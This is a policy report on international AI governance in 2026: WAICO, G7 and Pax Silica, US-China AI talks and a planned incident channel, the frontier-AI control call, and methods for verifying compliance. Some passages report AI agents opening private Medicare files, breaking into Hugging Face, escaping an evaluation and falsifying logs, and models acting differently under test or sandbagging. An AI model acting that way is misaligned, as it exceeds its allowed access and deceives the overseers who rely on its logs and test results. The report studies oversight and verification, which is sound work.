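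According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), Russia's interests include preventing digital inequality, which the AI race could worsen. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI. An unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and that it presents itself as speaking for countries left behind in the AI race.

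Iran was the most explicit about what it wanted. At the Beijing meeting, foreign ministry official Mohammad Reza Ghaebi called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models and criticized technological restrictions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A second official, Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, described a possible exchange of Chinese technology for Iranian specialists, theoretical knowledge and places to apply AI.

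Iran also proposed that WAICO set up a department for AI ethics, and Fatemizadeh said some members had welcomed the idea. The department could take up testing, though the proposal as reported includes no tests. Ghaebi also raised military AI and blamed its use by the United States and Israel for the deaths of 168 pupils at an Iranian school. The General Assembly kept military AI out of the Dialogue's mandate, so some governments may value WAICO as a place to discuss it. Discussing it there would make it harder for the United States to accept the Chinese ambassador's invitation to join.

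American sanctions on Iran and Russia are another obstacle. A testing body needs to share the details of its tests, and the details of a hacking test can help someone who wants to hack. The Network's members already disagree about how much sensitive material to publish. They would be far more reluctant to give it to an organization in which Russia and Iran are founding members, whatever they thought of China.

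### The Hiroshima process

The G7 started its own work on advanced AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop the most advanced systems. Under the code, companies should identify and reduce risks before and after release, using internal and independent external tests. The risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. The Seoul ministers listed similar severe dangers in 2024.

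The G7 added a reporting framework to the code in 2025. Companies, rather than governments, fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The framework has no common test or pass mark, and the OECD doesn't audit the answers.

Two developers could give similar answers when they report that outside experts tested their models for hacking ability, even if the tests were very different. One may have given the experts two days with a public chatbot, and the other two months with a version without safeguards. Readers could at least ask each company for the missing details, which they can't do if a developer reports nothing. Chinese developers have published safety results for very few of their models, so even these limited answers would be an improvement.

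The process has lost some political attention. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues noted that the leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian did not mention it. On safety, the leaders concentrated on children. They committed to age-appropriate systems and to action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also wanted advanced economies to move from separate national rules towards interoperable ones, and discussed sharing information about AI incidents.

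France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the discussions, along with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement a month later. It evidently saw no conflict between the two, and there is little conflict because neither places heavy demands on participants.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a supply-chain grouping that the US State Department coordinates, has even less to do with testing models. UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that observers see WAICO as its competitor. The two do compete for members and attention, but Pax Silica is mainly about who can supply the technology, while WAICO is mainly about who can get access to it.

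According to Tanner and colleagues, ten partners joined at the Washington summit in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

The grouping has some funding. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. At the summit it had previewed a design for a digital platform that would record where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that trusted shipments could pass through customs faster. The platform would start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities.

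This is a kind of technical standard, since exporters and customs officers would have to record the same information in compatible ways. It would help a government learn where a shipment of chips came from, but not whether a model trained on those chips can attack a corporate network. The two subjects are separate. Costa Rica, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and then, in Geneva, made the most detailed proposal on compatible AI testing.

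| Grouping | Legal form | What it asks on safety | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Treaty | Promotion of safe AI and harmonized technical standards, with no known test | No inspector in the public summaries |
| Hiroshima process | Voluntary code for companies | Risk assessment, internal and outside testing, public reports | No audit of the answers |
| Pax Silica | Nonbinding declaration | Secure supply chains rather than model tests | Customs checks on shipments, if the pilot succeeds |

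The Hiroshima process has the weakest hold on governments and yet comes closest to asking for tests of dangerous abilities.

### A forum for the excluded or an instrument of influence?

Supporters see WAICO as a place for countries that other forums have left out. Its membership and its aim of wider access fit this view, as does the attendance of ministers from countries that have never taken part in the G7's work. WAICO is also open to any state that accepts its founding principles, according to Ludovika. But membership may offer little that the UN doesn't, unless China supplies computing power, training or money, and the public summaries contain no figures for any of these. Members can get Chinese open-weight models without WAICO.

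Critics see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese influence that imposes few obligations. China proposed the organization, hosts it and holds the treaty. The Business Times argued that WAICO could shape how countries use AI even without authority. The newsletter foreignaffairsinfo, in *Two Symphonies, One World*, explained one way this could work: a poor country will often choose a free Chinese model over an expensive American one, and developers then build later products around it. A harmonized standard could reinforce that choice if it matched what Chinese suppliers already sell.

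The critics are right about the lack of known commitments, but that partly weakens their other claim. If the organization can't oblige Kazakhstan to do anything, it can't stop Kazakhstan from belonging to Pax Silica. Chinese influence would have to come through money, staff and convenience. Those can be powerful, particularly in a country with few engineers of its own, but they work slowly and other suppliers can compete.

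Both readings can be true. China can gain influence by giving poorer countries something they want, as donors often do. For safety standards, it matters more whether the members use their position to ask for anything in return. For example, before its ministries adopt Chinese models, Tanzania could ask the developers for test results in Swahili, a language in which the Network found weak safeguards. China has institutions that could run such tests, including members of CnAISDA, and Tanzanian graders could check the answers. That would fall within WAICO's aims as the RCC describes them, and would require no secret material or agreement with Washington.

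## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing include both leading AI powers, which WAICO, the G7 and Pax Silica do not. Since May 2024 the two governments have held one specialist meeting on AI, made a statement about nuclear weapons and discussed AI at three summits between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They have agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of AI incidents, but they have not published rules for those warnings or agreed on how to test models.

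### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Chinese state radio, in an account carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, described it as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue. China said it was willing to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards for AI, but objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides issued no joint statement, and their specialists are not known to have met again in that format.

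In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. It is still the clearest commitment on AI that they have made to each other, but it covers very little. A president who ordered a launch because an AI warning system had misread radar data would not be breaking it. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither can check the other's compliance and neither had proposed handing the decision to a machine. Little further cooperation followed before 2026, according to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24.

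### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. TAG24 reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments did not formalize the dialogue at that point, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

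According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the presidents also agreed to call the overall relationship a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials later described the AI dialogue as integral to that vision. This link gives the dialogue the presidents' support, but it also means that a dispute over another issue, such as Taiwan or tariffs, could interrupt talks about hacking agents.

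### New York and Washington, September 2026

On September 20 Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, is mostly about trade and has only one sentence on AI, at the end. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. China had already called the Geneva meeting a first.

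Using the trade mechanism is practical because He and Bessent meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But neither is an expert on testing AI models, and because they also negotiate tariffs, either could be tempted to trade a concession on AI safety for one on something else.

Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The presidents endorsed the dialogue and the channel in Washington later that week. The table compares what each government reported in September and November.

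| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both presidents agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
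| Sharing of testing practices | Bessent expects it | No mention in the reported summit accounts |
| Human control, at Shenzhen | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |

The American wording for September comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two accounts match in substance and differ mainly in the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this and kept saying "artificial intelligence".

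The disagreement over the name could affect which incidents get reported. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which would exclude the agents that caused trouble in 2026. The Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general, so it probably intends no such limit. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could later argue that the agent involved was not "SI".

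The two governments also disagree about the dialogue's place in global governance. Asked by a reporter whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for the world, Guo said China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global rules for AI altogether. Bilateral talks suit both positions because they don't commit either government to a wider regime.

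### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account, summarized in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The Chinese account also includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

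The most specific claim about the meeting came from Bessent alone, who told the American broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

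Bessent also described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point, "major military actions" at another, and later the launch of a major operation. If an officer ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the third version would permit this because a human launched the operation, but the first would seem to forbid it. Xi's remark about human control doesn't mention the military and is compatible with all three versions.

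Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. This would be a problem even under Bessent's strictest version, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation every few seconds is involved in each decision but isn't really making it. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

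### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Whether the White House's "next exchange" took place depends partly on what counts as a meeting. The Korea Times wrote that the phrase probably meant the Shenzhen summit. If so, the exchange took place, but the hour of talks also covered trade, Taiwan and drugs, which can't have left much time for AI.

However, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported on November 21 that the two governments had confirmed a separate dialogue for November 27, which would follow the September talks led by He and Bessent. According to the report, trade officials were preparing it, and the teams had been discussing the agenda and participants online and in person. A formal November session is plausible, but whether it took place is unconfirmed, and no outcome is known.

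### The undefined parts of the incident channel

The channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly when an AI system causes a serious incident. As the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out, the White House did not say in September when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Bessent later said it would carry prompt warnings of "serious incidents", but he gave no deadline and did not say what would count as serious.

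Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident would include the theft of a model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a more specific trigger in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*: an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

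Triolo's definition would catch incidents early but could produce many minor reports. Chan's would keep the channel for emergencies, but the warning might come only after people had been hurt. A combination might work better, with technical staff exchanging minor reports and officials handling severe cases.

Neither government has said who will answer. Triolo thought technical staff could work from existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. She also distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The recipient of a warning would want to know which had happened, but the sender might not know yet.

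The governments would also have to decide what to share. A notice with only the time and the affected systems would reveal little. Details of how the agent broke in would help the other side repair the damage, but could also show what American or Chinese models can do. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well the governments protect such information. Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", including discussions of incidents already in the public record, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This would let officials practice using the channel before they needed it.

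### The presidential hotline of 1998

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a direct telephone line between their presidents. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin used it that May to discuss nuclear tests in South Asia. A year later, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was an accident. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, Lim and Kok recall, and Jiang did not speak to Clinton for about a week.

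The line worked when both presidents were worried about other countries, but failed when one had to explain what his own forces had done. The AI channel is mainly for incidents like the second. Two episodes are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that installing a line is easier than getting someone to answer it while the injured side is angry and still deciding how to respond. Technical staff might be freer than a president to answer, if their superiors had told them in advance what they could say.

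Regular meetings may help more than the line itself. American and Chinese naval officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November to review how well both sides had followed agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also mentions a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on November 2 and 3. The officers can compare encounters with the agreed rules, but the AI channel has no such rules yet.

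Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He recommended designated contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents. These would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when miscalculation is most dangerous.

### If the Medicare files had been Chinese

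On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on September 10, 84 days later. Suppose the files had instead belonged to a Chinese health agency, and the US government had learned of the breach on September 10.

The channel did not exist then, but even under the terms announced so far, the United States would have had no clear obligation to report the breach, because that would depend on a definition the governments have not yet agreed on.

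| Possible trigger | Would it cover the files? |
|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorized access (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not, if the agent only read them |
| A possible threat to national security (the US proposal in New York) | It depends on what the files contained |

A deadline between governments can't make up for late reporting by companies. If the governments had chosen Triolo's trigger and a 72-hour deadline, counted from when Washington learned of the incident, Washington could have waited until September 13, 87 days after the breach, and still complied.

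It would be better to count from the day the company discovered the breach, but the company might take weeks to notice it. The 84 days include the time before discovery and any delay in reporting afterwards. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, and a duty to report would shorten the delay.

China might also have discovered the breach first. Its investigators would have seen someone opening government files from an American company's servers, with no obvious way to tell a stray AI agent from an American spy. They would need to ask Washington about it, so the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. Washington would then have to find out within hours which company's agent was responsible and whether a person had directed it.

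The company's logs would be the natural evidence, but agents can tamper with them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Records that the agent can't alter would solve this problem, but China would still have reason to doubt records that came from an American company through the American government.

The United States lacks the domestic rules for this. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills including the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to a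 regulator by any deadline. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and can't make reporting compulsory on its own.

Some US states have reporting laws. California gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". That is much shorter than 84 days, but California's definition is mostly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might not cover an agent that only opened files. Even if it did, the company would report to California, which is not part of the channel with China.

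China has the opposite problem. Lee and Hedlin describe a government with broad authority over technology companies and recent requirements for safety testing and tracing models. But the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and others share oversight. Some of these agencies lack technical staff, while many experts work in research institutes that can't demand a company's internal records. If a Chinese agent opened American health files, several offices in Beijing might have the power to investigate, but it is unclear which one American officials should call.

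Before the channel could have handled the Medicare case reliably, each country would have needed:

- a duty on developers to keep records that link an agent's actions to the company, customer or employee running it
- a duty to report unauthorized access to outside systems within a fixed time, even if the agent caused no damage
- one office with technical staff, which receives the reports and has permission to share them abroad

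The plan would still miss much of what people do with open-weight models. If someone in a third country downloaded DeepSeek's latest model and ran an agent on it, DeepSeek would have nothing to report because it couldn't see what the agent did. The governments would need help from whoever ran the agent or rented out the computers it ran on. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, said that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the plan.

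### The planned exchange of testing practices

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reported that Bessent raised the exchange of testing practices in a speech in New York on November 10. He did not announce a joint test, a shared benchmark or any duty to accept the other side's results. The exchange could range from two officials presenting slides to engineers comparing code.

At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical discussions that would suit such an exchange, on how to measure loss of control and how to test systems that behave differently once they recognize a test. He also asked how testers can build closed environments that contain the models. The last subject is especially useful given the Hugging Face incident, in which agents escaped from an evaluation.

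James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries viewed the risks differently and data was lacking. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic topics. Sheehan expected at best something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. China Daily's account of the event described equally modest hopes for November, including a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents across borders.

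The talks would first have to include testers. Bessent and He can approve an exchange, but CAISI, the American testing body, has the relevant experience. Its annual budget is $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin. China has no equivalent central body, so it would have to assemble a delegation from its institutes and regulators. Chan stressed that official approval from Beijing matters even if the dialogue starts small, because Chinese institutions would then know that they may take part.

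### The chip rule and the copying dispute

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Earlier controls mainly limited which chips companies could ship to China, so Chinese developers could still rent computing power in data centers abroad. The new rules are meant to prevent this. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

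The presidents still met and discussed AI despite the dispute, but it makes the talks harder to sustain. China was already objecting to American restrictions in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that the man leading the safety talks also wants to slow China down. Bessent sees no contradiction, and a country can want both a lead and a warning system, just as rival navies build ships while agreeing on rules to avoid collisions.

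The chip rule could also affect testing. Lee and Hedlin argue that Chinese companies, evaluators and agencies need better access to computing power to evaluate models. If any of them rent it abroad, the rule could make this shortage worse. Testing takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so the United States could in principle allow it while restricting training. But American officials would have to be confident that nobody was using the chips for anything else. The Commerce Department would be involved in both decisions, since it issued the chip rule and houses CAISI.

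The dispute about copying is closer to the subject of the talks. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless, Lim and Kok reported. The two governments still held their AI talks in New York twelve days after the accusation.

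The accusation could still limit what testers can exchange. A tester who records a model's answers to thousands of prompts, as in the Network's multilingual exercise, can look much like a company preparing to copy the model. An American developer would therefore be wary of giving a Chinese institute extensive access, even for a real safety test. Testers could avoid this problem by exchanging descriptions of methods, which would not require access to a closed model.

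Accusations of copying could also overload the incident channel. If Washington treated distillation as model theft, it might report suspected campaigns through the channel, and Beijing would deny them. Officials might then respond more slowly to a warning about an AI agent in a power grid. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, thought the governments could take up distillation in later meetings, once they had built some trust. It would be sensible to keep distillation out of the channel until then.

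### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to have a fourth meeting in 2026 at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies. The summit is on December 14 and 15 at Trump National Doral, a resort that Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that the United States had cut back the G20 agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

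In September, the two leaders planned to attend each other's summits. On December 4, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026), Trump said he expected China to be represented in Miami, which is weaker than saying that Xi would attend.

The Miami meeting will probably focus on trade. AsiaOne expected it to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and with the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. Neither government is known to have promised a new AI agreement for the meeting. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel in the autumn that the limited results of the Washington summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

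Even so, the presidents could make the September agreement more useful without a broader deal. They could name the two offices that will answer messages on the channel, set a date for a first test message, and ask their technical staff to work through the Medicare case as an exercise. None of this would require either side to make concessions on chips or admit to copying.

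## Proposals for an international body that sets standards and checks them

In September 2026, while the United States and China were preparing their own dialogue, 20 other governments and the European Commission urged countries to explore an international institution that could set standards for frontier models and help verify that developers follow them. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal on September 21, alongside the UN General Assembly in New York.

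### The call for control of frontier models

The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
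3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The list of signatories covers 20 countries, although news reports often give 22. It has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission, perhaps because another government had joined.

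No government with a leading frontier developer signed. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Italy and Poland at the launch, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Canada and the United Arab Emirates have developers that joined the Seoul commitments, but their models don't compete with the strongest American or Chinese ones. The signatories have some testing experience, since Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU belong to the Network of testing institutes. Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, also signed.

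The call uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, but it asks states only to "explore" setting up an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

Thresholds would be hard to choose. If states had agreed to meet once any model completed the simulated network attack used to test Kimi K3, the meeting would already be overdue, because the strongest American models had completed it several times by July. If they instead chose a successful attack on a well-defended network, they would first need a test that includes defenders, or they might learn from a real attack that a model had crossed the threshold.

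Stubb himself preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), within the UN. But he wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, which relayed his interview with Politico. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would take it up, because both groups are more focused than the UN.

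### The Security Council meeting

France convened the Security Council on September 23 to discuss AI and international security. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members, as did Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel.

According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and for common global standards for testing the risks of misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring abilities and assessing risks, and said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.

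These requests are similar to the call's, and they came from two of the companies that such an institution would inspect. But they are weak evidence that the companies would accept a decision they disliked. In dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe, but Anthropic would still decide how much was necessary.

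Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. He asked for compulsory sharing of full agent traces, which record what an agent did. He also said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A safety standard that rewarded models for refusing every question about hacking would have made that defense harder.

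President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this to the Council, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance," according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Earlier in the year, he had said that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. Kratsios did not reject testing itself. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he listed work with frontier laboratories on evaluations among the administration's achievements.

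China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer cooperation and equal attention to development and security. He criticized exclusive technology "cliques" that force countries to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) summarizes his argument that such groups would also split technical standards and leave systems incompatible.

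António Guterres welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian call on the day it appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and endorsed exploring an institution with the three functions listed in the call. His support puts the idea on the UN's agenda, but he can't create such an institution himself.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Seven weeks after the call, nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text in Paris. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already supported the call, while France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were new. The United States government did not sign, but the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

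The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardized format and to create a public repository that could hold test protocols and results. These commitments are more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration, and they would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

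The commitments, however, include no international institution. Companies promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so OpenAI and Anthropic could probably comply by continuing the tests they already allow. The signatories would only explore whether a mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help. Britain and Norway followed on November 12 with their own joint statement, which includes cooperation on international governance (UK Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

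### What inspectors would have to check

Neither text explains how verification would work. The method would depend on the rule. For example, a rule might require developers to let outside testers examine any model before release if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's law. Inspectors would need to know who had trained such models, whether anyone had hidden one, and what the models could do.

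Developers could report each large training run, including the chips, data and settings they used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it led from one snapshot to the next. This would expose a developer who lied about how it had made a model.

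Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country declares a million chips and a company secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include none of those 10,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors would therefore catch the run about 95% of the time.

But they would not detect anything on chips the country had not declared. A limit on calculations also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer can reach that ability after three years with an eighth of the original amount, and stay below the limit.

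Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by comparing factory records with the serial numbers they see in data centers. This would be easier because few factories can make the most advanced AI chips. Owners would have to hand over broken chips so that they couldn't report working ones as scrap. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories, because American and Taiwanese sales records don't cover chips made there.

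Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a coded request and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. This could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another continent, but not what the chip was calculating.

Small errors in the count would matter. If inspectors lost track of 1% of a million chips, 10,000 would be missing. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ calculations in about 290 days. Newer chips would be faster. Counting chips would therefore make a secret frontier model slower and more expensive to build, but not impossible. It would do little about models that already exist, because running a downloaded model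 takes far fewer chips than training it.

**Tests on the developer's premises.** Inspectors have to test a model to learn whether it can attack a network or help make a pathogen, because counting chips does not show this directly. At the developer's site, they could test a version without safeguards, question the engineers, and read records of earlier tests. They could also find powerful models that the developer uses internally, which tests before a public release would miss. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

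A developer could show inspectors the wrong model. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights, would help inspectors check later that the developer was running the model they had tested, because any change to the weights would almost certainly change the code. The hash can't show whether someone trained the model to do badly on the test. Inspectors might bring out a hidden ability by briefly training a copy on similar tasks, but this would give people from a rival country a lot of access to the model.

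Testing AI models in a sealed computing environment could protect both developers, who fear that inspectors will steal their models, and inspectors, who fear that developers will learn the test questions. Both sides would first inspect the equipment and software. The developer would then load the model, and the inspectors would load the tasks. The machine would release only the results both sides had agreed to share, then erase everything else. American and Chinese testers could in principle evaluate a closed model this way without seeing its weights.

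Releasing less information from a sealed test protects secrets better but makes the result harder to interpret. In the Network's hacking exercise, many failed attempts showed signs of faults in the test environment. Inspectors who receive only a score can't tell whether the model was weak or the test was broken, but sharing the full transcript might reveal how to carry out an attack. A sealed test also can't fully reproduce the internet, where agents do much of their work.

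Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, which is a problem when American companies designed most of it. Some chips have protected areas meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. In 2025, academics at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to break such protections on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a government hosting a test would have. Joint custody of the equipment, with guards and seals from both sides, would be safer than relying on the chip alone.

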